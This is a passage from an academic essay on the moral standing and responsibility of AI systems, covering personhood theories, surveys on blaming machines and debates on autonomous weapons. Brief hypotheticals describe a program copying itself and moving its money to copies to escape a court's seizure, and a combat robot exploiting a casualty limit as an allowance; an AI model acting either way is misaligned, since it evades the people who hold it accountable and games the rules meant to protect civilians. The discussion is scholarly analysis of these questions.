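Bryson argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that people decide the moral standing of machines rather than discover it, because they design both their machines and their ethical systems. They therefore have to decide what to build, and she concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. This would avoid the problem if everyone complied and knew which designs to avoid. But engineers would need a theory of moral standing to know that, and nobody has one. The rule also doesn't cover how to treat such a machine once a careless company has built it.

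Relational theories start from how people and machines live together. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that moral consideration grows out of social relations rather than the entity's inner properties. Gunkel, in *The Machine Question* (2012), is also sceptical about inner properties. He argues that consciousness has no settled definition, that nobody can observe another mind directly, and that people who talk about animal suffering tend to think of appealing animals and forget reptiles and insects. He thinks ethics should begin with the encounter between the parties, before either knows what the other is.

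The view that moral status depends on social relations describes fairly well how people come to care about animals, and many users already attribute feelings to chatbots. It has a serious weakness as a theory of who matters, because slaves also stood in a social relation to their masters and counted for little in it. To say that the masters were wrong, one has to point to something about the slaves that the masters ignored, such as their capacity to suffer. Companies could also exploit the theory by giving a product large eyes and a trembling voice so that people care about it.

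People may also have reasons to treat machines well that don't depend on the machines' moral standing. *The New Breed*, a Times Higher Education review of Darling's book, quotes her view that "Even if they themselves can't feel, we might feel for them." This extends Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to robots, and it holds only if people who kick robots become more callous. Even then, someone who kicks a robot wrongs only whoever later suffers from that callousness.

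*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to stop looking for a single answer to whether AI systems are persons. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to an entity because doing so solves a problem. A society can grant some of these without the others, just as someone may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, even if nobody believes it is conscious.

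Leibo and colleagues' two main examples are a ship and a river. Maritime courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues think some machines will resemble the ship, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Others may resemble the river. A family might spend decades with an AI trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages, and come to feel a duty to look after it.

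This approach suits a pure agent well, since a society can give it responsibilities without rights. It works less well for a machine that might suffer. Leibo and colleagues ask which bundle of rights and responsibilities would be useful, but the answer depends on whose interests count. Counting the machine's own interests assumes that it is a moral patient. If its interests do not count, a society could find it useful to ignore the machine's pain, as slaveholding societies found it useful to ignore human pain. List avoids this difficulty in his account of derivative rights by first stating whose interests matter, although he then has to defend that choice.

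### Counting machines

All of these views depend on there being an individual to blame, protect or register. This is rarely in doubt for people and dogs, because each has one body and one life, but it is less clear for software. Suppose a company runs one language model for 50 shops. Each shop has an agent with its own file of notes, and 2,000 customers are chatting with these agents. Counting models gives one individual, counting agents gives 50, and counting conversations gives 2,000.

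| What counts as one individual | How many there are | What a correction would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1 | Retraining changes the behaviour in every shop |
| An agent with its own notes | 50 | Deleting the notes changes the behaviour in one shop |
| A single conversation | 2,000 | Ending it affects one customer |

The hardware does not settle the matter, because one computer can process many conversations at once and a conversation can move from one computer to another between replies. Leibo and colleagues choose the middle row because they are interested in long-running agents that remember past dealings and adapt to them. That choice is sensible for deciding whom a customer has been dealing with, but less helpful for explaining why something went wrong.

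Suppose an agent falsely accuses a customer of fraud in one of the conversations. If a misleading note caused the accusation, the fault lies with that shop's agent, and deleting the note will fix it. If the cause was a tendency in the weights, the other 49 agents would have made the same accusation in the same circumstances, and it seems arbitrary to single out the one that met this customer. Nobody blames one identical twin for the other's crime, because each has her own character and history despite their shared genes, whereas two conversations with the same model may differ only in what the customers typed.

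An engineer can save a conversation with a machine after its tenth message and continue it in two directions. If one branch then commits a fraud planned by the eighth message, the innocent branch also remembers making the plan. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit used imaginary cases of people who split in two to test theories of personal identity. Splitting is an ordinary operation for software, and there is no established moral practice for dealing with it.

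The same uncertainty affects harm. Deleting one of two exact copies may destroy nothing, but if both copies are in pain, there may be twice as much pain. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that duplicating a conscious brain duplicates the experience, though others find it odd that an exact repetition should add anything. How individuals are counted greatly affects any precaution based on probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that the model supports conscious individuals, 100,000 simultaneous conversations represent an expected 1,000 moral patients when each conversation counts as one, but only 0.01 when the weights count as the only individual. If every individual had an equal right, such as a vote, a company could abuse it by creating a million new voters overnight.

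Counting can be difficult even when the individuals are clear. Heine and Quintavalla describe networks of AI systems that learn from one another, such as flight-booking programs that discover how to keep prices high together. Perhaps no single program made the decision, and the companies that own the programs may have had no agreement with each other.

Leibo and colleagues want every AI agent that bears responsibilities to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Either an official register or a cryptographic identity that is hard to forge could provide the address. This would help a customer who needs to know which agent made a promise. But the comparison with ships is weaker here, because a ship cannot copy itself. Arresting a ship deprives its owner of it, but if a court seizes one copy of a program, identical copies may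 keep running elsewhere under other names. The court would do better to seize the program's money, unless the program had already moved it to a copy.

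## Experiments and surveys on how people judge machines

Leibo and colleagues would let societies decide which rights and duties a machine has, and on one reading of Strawson, a machine is responsible if people sincerely resent it. On either view, people's judgments of machines matter. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these judgments mostly by asking people to read a short story and rate the machine in it.

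### Thinking without feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys about the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that made faces and babbled at people. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. For each of the 78 possible pairs of characters, the respondent said which of the two ranked higher.

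The 18 capacities formed two groups, which Gray and colleagues called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency included self-control, memory and planning. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. They gave the robot almost no experience and some agency, though less than they gave an adult human.

These groups matched the distinction between moral agents and moral patients surprisingly well. How much a character seemed to deserve punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with its agency (0.82) than with its experience (0.22). How painful respondents thought it would be to harm the character correlated more strongly with its experience (0.85) than with its agency (0.26). Ordinary people therefore seem able to imagine something that can act wrongly even though nothing done to it would wrong it.

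However, the link between agency and punishment results partly from how agency was defined, because one of its seven capacities was "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". The correlations are also based on only 13 characters. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%, so a single scale from no mind to a full mind would have described most characters fairly well. The respondents were volunteers, and Gray and colleagues report that 64% were women and 78% were white.

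A more recent study by Noh, cited by Tibebu and Shemtaga, gives some support to the main finding. Laypeople in the study routinely treated AI as a moral agent while denying that it was conscious. Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that most psychological research on the subject predates the recent advances in AI. They asked AI researchers and the public whether and when AI would have subjective experience, who should determine this, and how people should treat such systems. They use "subjective experience" to cover both consciousness and sentience, which they define as experience that feels good or bad. Someone who predicts that AI will have subjective experience is therefore not necessarily predicting that it will be able to suffer.

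### Who should decide

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) examines whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. Its nine studies used online participants in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision and rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

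| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery, patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The patient was a child hit by a car. An operation could prevent permanent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. Participants rated a machine that chose the operation and cured the boy about the same as a doctor whose choice killed him. The two ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, but they suggest that bad results are not the only thing people fear.

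Bigman and Gray think people find machine decision-makers less acceptable partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. In the parole study, participants gave the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while a human committee got 3.88 and 3.70. Participants who saw less mind in the decision-maker also tended to find its role less acceptable. That is only a correlation, and a more direct test did not support the explanation. When the medical computer spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability hardly changed. Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine unnerved people. Another possibility is that participants still saw too little feeling in the computer to change their judgment.

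The computer's success rate influenced people more, provided they could compare it with a doctor's. When a doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when each participant rated only one of the two, the computer with the 95% rate received no higher ratings than an average doctor. People were more comfortable with the computer advising the doctor. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the computer to decide.

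All of these decisions were morally serious, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might object just as much to machines making decisions with no moral content. The studies therefore show that people are reluctant to let machines make decisions, but not that their reluctance has much to do with morality.

### Different blame for the same choice

Suppose four people will die unless someone sacrifices a fifth. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three studies of this kind of dilemma. Participants blamed a human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. The two countries differed somewhat in how far people treated robots as moral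 agents and which norms they applied to them.

*Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, used a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same. An expectation that machines will save as many lives as possible therefore cannot fully explain how people judge them. Perhaps people mainly expect a robot to act when it can help, and care about whom it helps as well as how many.

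Even when people think a human and a machine should do the same thing, they may blame them differently. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked people whether a human drone pilot should launch a missile strike, or whether an artificial agent should. In both cases, more than 80% of the participants whose judgements they compared said yes, but the pattern of blame still depended on whether the agent was human. The researchers think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. For example, a pilot can say that his commander approved the strike, but the same excuse may sound odd from a drone. If they are right, people apply the same idea of blame to humans and machines but make different assumptions about their circumstances.

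### What the machine knew

Moral responsibility normally requires knowledge, so one way to test whether people seriously blame a machine is to see if their blame depends on what it knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

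Knowledge made by far the biggest difference. Participants thought it was wrong to use the fertiliser knowingly, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. They attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the others. To check whether this was only a figure of speech, Stuart and Kneer let participants rate more cautious wordings, including that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks or merely "had information". Participants did not prefer these wordings for the robot. This is fairly good evidence that they meant this literally, though not that they had thought much about what a robot's knowledge would be.

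Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm prompts people to look for a human who is truly responsible. They warn that a robot trained on people's blame might learn to prefer riskier situations. The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it did not. In their next experiment, the outcome did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the robot.

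*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports that experiment, which used a similar story with 347 participants and three versions of the robot. The simplest had concepts such as potatoes and dollars, but not pollution or human health. The second also had concepts of pollution and human health, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, and had learned to associate "distress" with a low battery. All three were aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater.

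Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it understands other minds. But the second robot also understood pollution and health, which the first did not, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Giving the third robot emotions did not increase blame. This suggests that ordinary people, like Semler and unlike Véliz, can blame something without first attributing feelings to it. A low battery is a poor substitute for pain, though, and participants may not have believed that the third robot felt anything.

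The participants also judged it equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser, although they blamed the simplest one much less. Floridi and Sanders, who separate accountability from blame, would expect this. But the participants may have meant only that using the fertiliser was a bad idea, whoever or whatever made the decision.

### Sharing blame with people

Machines often work with people, which affects how much blame each receives. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, compared cars that a human or a machine controlled alone with cars in which the two shared control. In one set of crashes, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. The machine's average blame was 75.6 when the car was fully autonomous, 59.5 when the machine drove with a human ready to intervene, and 48.5 when it was the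 backup for a human driver.

The machine made the same mistake whether it shared the car with a human or with another machine, so participants seem to have blamed it less because a human was present. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed a machine as much as a human. They also put some blame on people who had no part in driving the car, even when it was fully autonomous. These results are a reason to check whether juries or the public blame human operators unfairly after real crashes, though they do not prove that this happens.

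Kneer and Stuart found signs of a shift in the opposite direction, from the owner to the machine. Participants judged the farming company less reckless and its conduct less wrong when it used one of the more sophisticated robots. The difference in blame fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a company could protect its reputation by describing its product as clever, even if that was an exaggeration.

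The participants in these experiments seem to have treated responsibility somewhat like a fixed amount to be divided among those involved, a view that Baum and colleagues reject. Many philosophers would call this a mistake, at least where the human did the same thing in both cases.

"Responsibility" also covers several ideas, and people apply some of them to machines more than others. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about AI systems and humans that advised on bail or decided it. For both AI systems and humans, participants rated answerability highest and blame and legal liability lowest. Reporting only that people hold AI responsible would be misleading, because participants mostly wanted an explanation. Current systems may be unable to give a reliable one.

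What people say about responsibility does not always predict what they do. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who had acted on advice from an AI with people who had acted on advice from a human. Participants considered those who followed the AI more responsible, but did not punish them more. Participants who punished and those who did not had similar views about responsibility, so the gap does not seem to come from participants who did not care about punishing anyone. Ratings of blame in other experiments may also be a poor guide to what people would do.

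Machines can also affect how their users behave. Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this partly with a tax game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to report their earnings and pay 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $10 would keep $6.50 by reporting all of it and $10 by reporting nothing. Human and machine agents, including language models, reported earnings on other people's instructions, and the researchers compared the honesty of the agents' reports with what those people had intended.

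Delegation may make it easier for a person to do wrong, possibly because someone who tells an agent to keep as much money as possible never has to state a false figure herself. If she knows what her instruction will lead to, she is no less to blame for delegating, and there is no responsibility gap.

### Punishment that nobody expects to work

Danaher's retribution gap depends on people's desire to punish. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested whether people want to punish the machine itself. They gave 3,315 Americans a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war, and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. The table shows average ratings in the main study, on a scale from 0 to 3.

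| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines to some extent, although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or satisfy the need for retribution (−0.89). They opposed giving machines physical independence or letting them own assets, although a court could not take compensation from a machine that owned nothing.

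Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction, and to some extent it is, but the averages combine people with quite different views. A significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine, and those who thought punishment would deter machines tended to want more of it. Part of the conflict is therefore between people rather than within individuals. But the correlation between expecting deterrence and wanting punishment was only 0.34, so many participants must have wanted a punishment they did not expect to deter anything.

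Participants may have thought of punishing a robot as correcting it, which would make sense even if it could not suffer or be afraid. They did think machines could learn from their mistakes, rating this at 0.55. However, participants who believed more strongly in reform did not want more punishment, which counts against this explanation. Lima and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including that people want to punish the machine to teach humans that an act is wrong.

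It is also unclear how people should respond to the desire to punish. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether we can conclude anything about what ought to happen from the fact that people are retributive. If the desire is only a reflex that evolved for dealing with other people, it may be right to restrain it rather than look for something to punish. A legal system that ignored the desire might still lose public trust, so lawmakers have a practical reason to know how strong it is.

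### A new category or a stretched one

If people are stretching the human category to include machines, the same facts should affect blame for humans and machines in the same way, even if machines receive less blame overall. If they have formed a new category, different facts should matter. The Jarvis experiment favours stretching, because knowledge made an act seem worse for a robot much as it did for a person. People in that experiment also blamed a company about as much as they blamed a human employee, so they had already stretched the category to include companies.

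The best evidence for a new category is the reversal in the dilemma with four lives at stake, where people blamed the human more for acting and the robot more for not acting. But participants may have assumed that a human would be horrified at having to kill someone and that a robot would not. They could then have judged both by the same rule and excused the human's hesitation. To test this explanation, an experiment would have to vary what participants believe about the robot's inner life and check whether the reversal disappears.

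The results so far better fit the idea that people stretch existing concepts to cover machines, but the questionnaires may encourage this. Stuart and Kneer's participants had to rate blame from 1 to 7 for a robot, just as for a person. They could choose "no blame at all" but could not reject the question as meaningless, so anyone who thought of the robot as a new kind of thing had no way to say so. The closest option was to put "knew" in quotation marks, which participants did not favour for the robot.

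These studies do not settle whether people are right to blame machines. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots fails to meet the rational conditions for blame and is itself morally wrong, and no survey could refute that. Stuart and Kneer reply that blame is a social practice, so if blaming machines became widespread, it would eventually gain moral and legal significance. They are probably right about the law, but their moral claim is much weaker, since animal trials were also a social practice with legal significance and did not make the animals guilty.

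Short stories also leave out much of what makes real cases difficult. The reader learns in one sentence that Jarvis knew about the pollution, whereas after a real accident it may take months to establish what information a system had and whether it amounted to knowledge. The stories also leave out personal stakes, such as a sick child or a lawsuit to pay for. The robot has a man's name and is called "he", and Stuart and Kneer worry that participants may have imagined a humanlike machine from the distant future. According to Kneer and Stuart, other research has found that people judge humanlike robots more as they judge humans. Most participants were Americans recruited online.

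The Jarvis experiments also provide little evidence about learning, which is central to Matthias's argument. The second varied what the robot could understand, but neither varied whether the robot had learned to use the fertiliser or a programmer had told it to. If participants would blame the company equally in both cases, then either they do not share Matthias's intuition or they blame the company for using such a robot at all. A further version, in which the company had tested the robot carefully, could help distinguish these explanations.

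## The record of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human approval. The best-known argument against such weapons comes from Robert Sparrow. His *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not through malfunction or mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or because the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow could find nobody to charge in this case, and he concluded that it would be wrong to send such machines to war.

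### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it used the machine. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Like List, Sparrow compares the programmers to the parents of a grown child.

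Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target and is responsible for any resulting deaths. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, which a shell cannot do. He argues that if the machine really makes the choice, the officer does not control that choice, and it is unfair to punish her for it.

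The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering must also matter to us, so that if we punished the machine and it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral patient, and sending it to fight would defeat the purpose of using machines, which was to avoid putting soldiers at risk.

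Sparrow compares his aircraft to a child soldier, who decides enough for himself that his commander does not fully control him, but who understands too little to deserve punishment. Matthias based his responsibility gap on people's loss of the ability to predict and control the machine. Sparrow adds that when an agent chooses its own ends, its choice removes everyone else's responsibility, even if the agent cannot bear that responsibility.

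The argument also needs a reason why somebody must be responsible. Sparrow takes it from just war theory, which concerns when and how it is permissible to fight. He says we owe it even to our enemies that someone answer for the decision to kill them, since otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their relatives, he argues, are entitled to know who made the decision and why. He accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

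Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma, but Sparrow did not expect armies to keep this rule. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link between the weapon and its supervisor. Once one country's weapons can fight without supervision, others have a strong incentive to follow. Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still much like artillery, so his argument was about machines that did not yet exist.

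### Tolerable risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller argue that Sparrow is wrong about child soldiers. They blame the adults who arm the children, such as Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda. They also blame armies that deploy robots that are nearly, but not fully, autonomous.

This works well when the commander should have expected trouble. For robots with a good record, Simpson and Müller rely on their comparison with bridges. Regulators set a required level of reliability, engineers build to it, and commanders use the robot only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the civilian deaths that result. As with a bridge, some deaths may still occur when everyone has met their duties.

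Civilians on the other side might object that they never agreed to bear this risk. Simpson and Müller answer them by comparing ways of reducing a danger to 20 million people. The first three rows below come from an example by the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death per person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
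| Burden a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half | None for 10 million, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the second, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nothing had been done, and they can fairly complain. The fourth policy benefits people unequally but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like the fourth policy, because the soldiers they replace would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less risk than from human troops. They would tolerate machine accidents in war if robots were less dangerous to civilians than an all-human army and as safe as is technologically feasible.

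The comparison assumes that the war would happen with or without robots. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that robots make war more likely because leaders can start one without risking their own troops. If robots halved the danger to civilians in each war but tripled the number of wars, the total danger would rise by half.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Zac Cogley makes a different objection. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it meets both conditions, and one of its soldiers then murders a prisoner. The battalion's good safety record would not settle whether he is to blame. Cogley is right about the soldier, and his point would also apply to Sparrow's aircraft, since it too acts deliberately. But Simpson and Müller's conditions suit a robot that merely mistakes a truck for an armoured vehicle, and such a robot is much closer to the weapons that armies can buy.

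Lawyers have a similar dispute. Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps in accountability for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the existing gaps for human soldiers, who commit no crime when they kill civilians by mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the existing gap is not inevitable and that nobody can cleanly compare the two gaps. The first point is a good reason to improve the law for human soldiers as well, but it does not show that a machine's mistake is worse than a soldier's.

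### Finding someone to answer

Others think Sparrow was too quick to rule out holding the commander responsible. Johannes Himmelreich argues that she has enough control over whether the weapon does harm to be responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that she may lack control but propose that she take responsibility in advance. A president or general would sign a "blank check", agreeing to accept the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. A ship's captain already accepts similar responsibility as part of the job. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons, and they suggest that if no leader will sign, nobody should deploy them.

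The proposal would give leaders a strong reason to be careful if someone could enforce it against a president. But it has the same limit as Kiener's declaration, since volunteering to answer for a harm does not make anyone blameworthy, and here the volunteer also faces punishment. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a responsible person need not have caused the act, but holding a general responsible seems fair mainly because she did cause something by sending the robots into battle. If that decision was reckless, she is to blame whether or not she agreed beforehand to take responsibility.

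Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that these weapons create a responsibility gap. If a weapon is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, so reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong. If it isn't an agent, it decides nothing. The people who built and used it are then responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen, and any remaining harm is an ordinary accident. Robillard thinks autonomous weapons are not genuine agents. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he treats the weapon as a social institution in physical form, and he sees no moral difference between a computer running a set of decision procedures and a building full of office workers carrying them out.

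Robillard's argument usefully corrects the habit of talking about a weapon's decisions as if no one had designed the procedure that produced them. But it is too simple to divide everything into agents and non-agents. A ten-year-old is neither a tool nor a fully responsible person, and Sparrow's argument is about machines in that middle position, so Robillard would have to show that no machine could be in it. For existing weapons he probably doesn't need to, because nothing suggests that they have ends of their own.

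Cogley defends the least popular option, punishing the robot. He expects that useful military robots will have to respond to moral criticism, since they will make mistakes and need to learn from them. He imagines an internal state called "machine guilt", not necessarily painful, which records that an action was wrong and how seriously, and changes how the robot values similar actions in future. Cogley argues that such a robot could deserve blame within its own field because it could recognise that it had done wrong, say so and change. Disabling it could also express condemnation and teach other robots. He concedes that this may not strictly be punishment, which by definition harms someone, but he thinks it achieves what makes punishment worthwhile.

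*Punishing Robots* makes a similar case without claiming that the robot is blameworthy. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by making its success depend on good conduct. Only retribution is impossible, and the paper doubts that retribution alone is worth much. Its example shows how crude such deterrence can be. A robot has orders to clear armed fighters from a house with four rooms and three civilians in each. The mission fails if the robot kills more than three unarmed people. If it clears three rooms without killing any civilians, it can throw grenades into the fourth and still succeed. A decent soldier would not treat the limit as an allowance. The paper concludes that a person should supervise the robot and revise its orders as it goes, which leaves the moral judgement to the supervisor.

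### The argument from respect

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) suspected that his earlier argument about responsibility depended on a demanding notion of autonomy. He wrote that some of the autonomous weapons then in early development seemed likely to have no agency at all. He turned instead to Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat enemies as persons, so that whatever we do to someone expresses an attitude to him and not merely to a situation. If a robot chooses whom to kill, nobody adopts any attitude to the victim. But if the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. She may not know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

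Sparrow therefore adds an argument from convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared understandings. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and Sparrow infers that using them expresses disrespect even if an officer is fully responsible. He thinks this justifies a treaty banning them as evil in themselves, though he admits the argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

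In a response also called *Robots and Respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) argue that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones. They add that sending robots is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible but robots would kill fewer civilians. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow grants that it is hard to show that a weapon is evil in itself from its indiscriminate effects, since an army can fence off and mark a minefield. Dean (2022) argues that governments can take account of public attitudes without a comprehensive ban.

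One important weakness of the comparison with corpses is that refusing a more accurate weapon might lead to more civilian deaths, whereas leaving the dead alone doesn't require anyone to die. Public revulsion may also fade as people get used to the technology, which would weaken the argument. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter morally to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him.

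### Four cases

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. According to the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the gun was one of eight in a row, each with a crew of four. All were set to manual, so the crews aimed at targets on the ground and clamped the barrels in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired a burst along the row. In January 2008, Ward, in *The Sunday Paper (Tech Ethics Edition)*, passed on a blogger's question about who should answer for robots' war crimes, with these deaths as the example, although the gun was not operating as a robot at the time.

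An inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the system that turns the gun, according to Neo Semono's *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (2008). Pins had sheared in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Leon Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the army and the police ruled out software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, a defence computing expert, disagreed about negligence. He believed that the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning too far, were missing. Either way, the questions about blame concern a broken part, a missing warning and perhaps a missing safety device.

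The second case is from Libya, where in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and "remotely engaged" the troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

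The passage describes what the weapons were programmed to do but leaves open what their operators did that day. It does not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or that one attacked in autonomous mode, though many news reports presented the incident as the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The manufacturer advertises machine learning for recognising targets, but there is no public evidence that the drones in Libya went on learning after their release. The passage is good evidence that a weapon with autonomous functions was present in a war, but it does little to establish who chose the targets.

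A common form of autonomy in Ukraine covers only the end of a drone's flight. An operator flies a small attack drone by video and marks a target, such as a vehicle. Software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link. Sparrow's comparison with artillery fits this quite well, since a person chooses the target and the software typically learns to recognise objects before the flight. But if the link is lost and the vehicle's crew then climb out with their hands up, the operator may be unable to call off the attack, and the drone may not recognise the surrender.

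Some drones may do more than this, but public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* says that human approval of each strike depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. This is close to what Sparrow predicted. The Lieber article proposes that commanders instead decide how much autonomy each certified system may have, in which area and for how long. A drone that reliably recognises tanks might then attack freely for six hours on an empty stretch of the front, but need approval near a village. The commander would be responsible for drawing the map of these areas. This seems fair if the map is accurate, but civilians move,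 so it may be out of date by the time the drone arrives.

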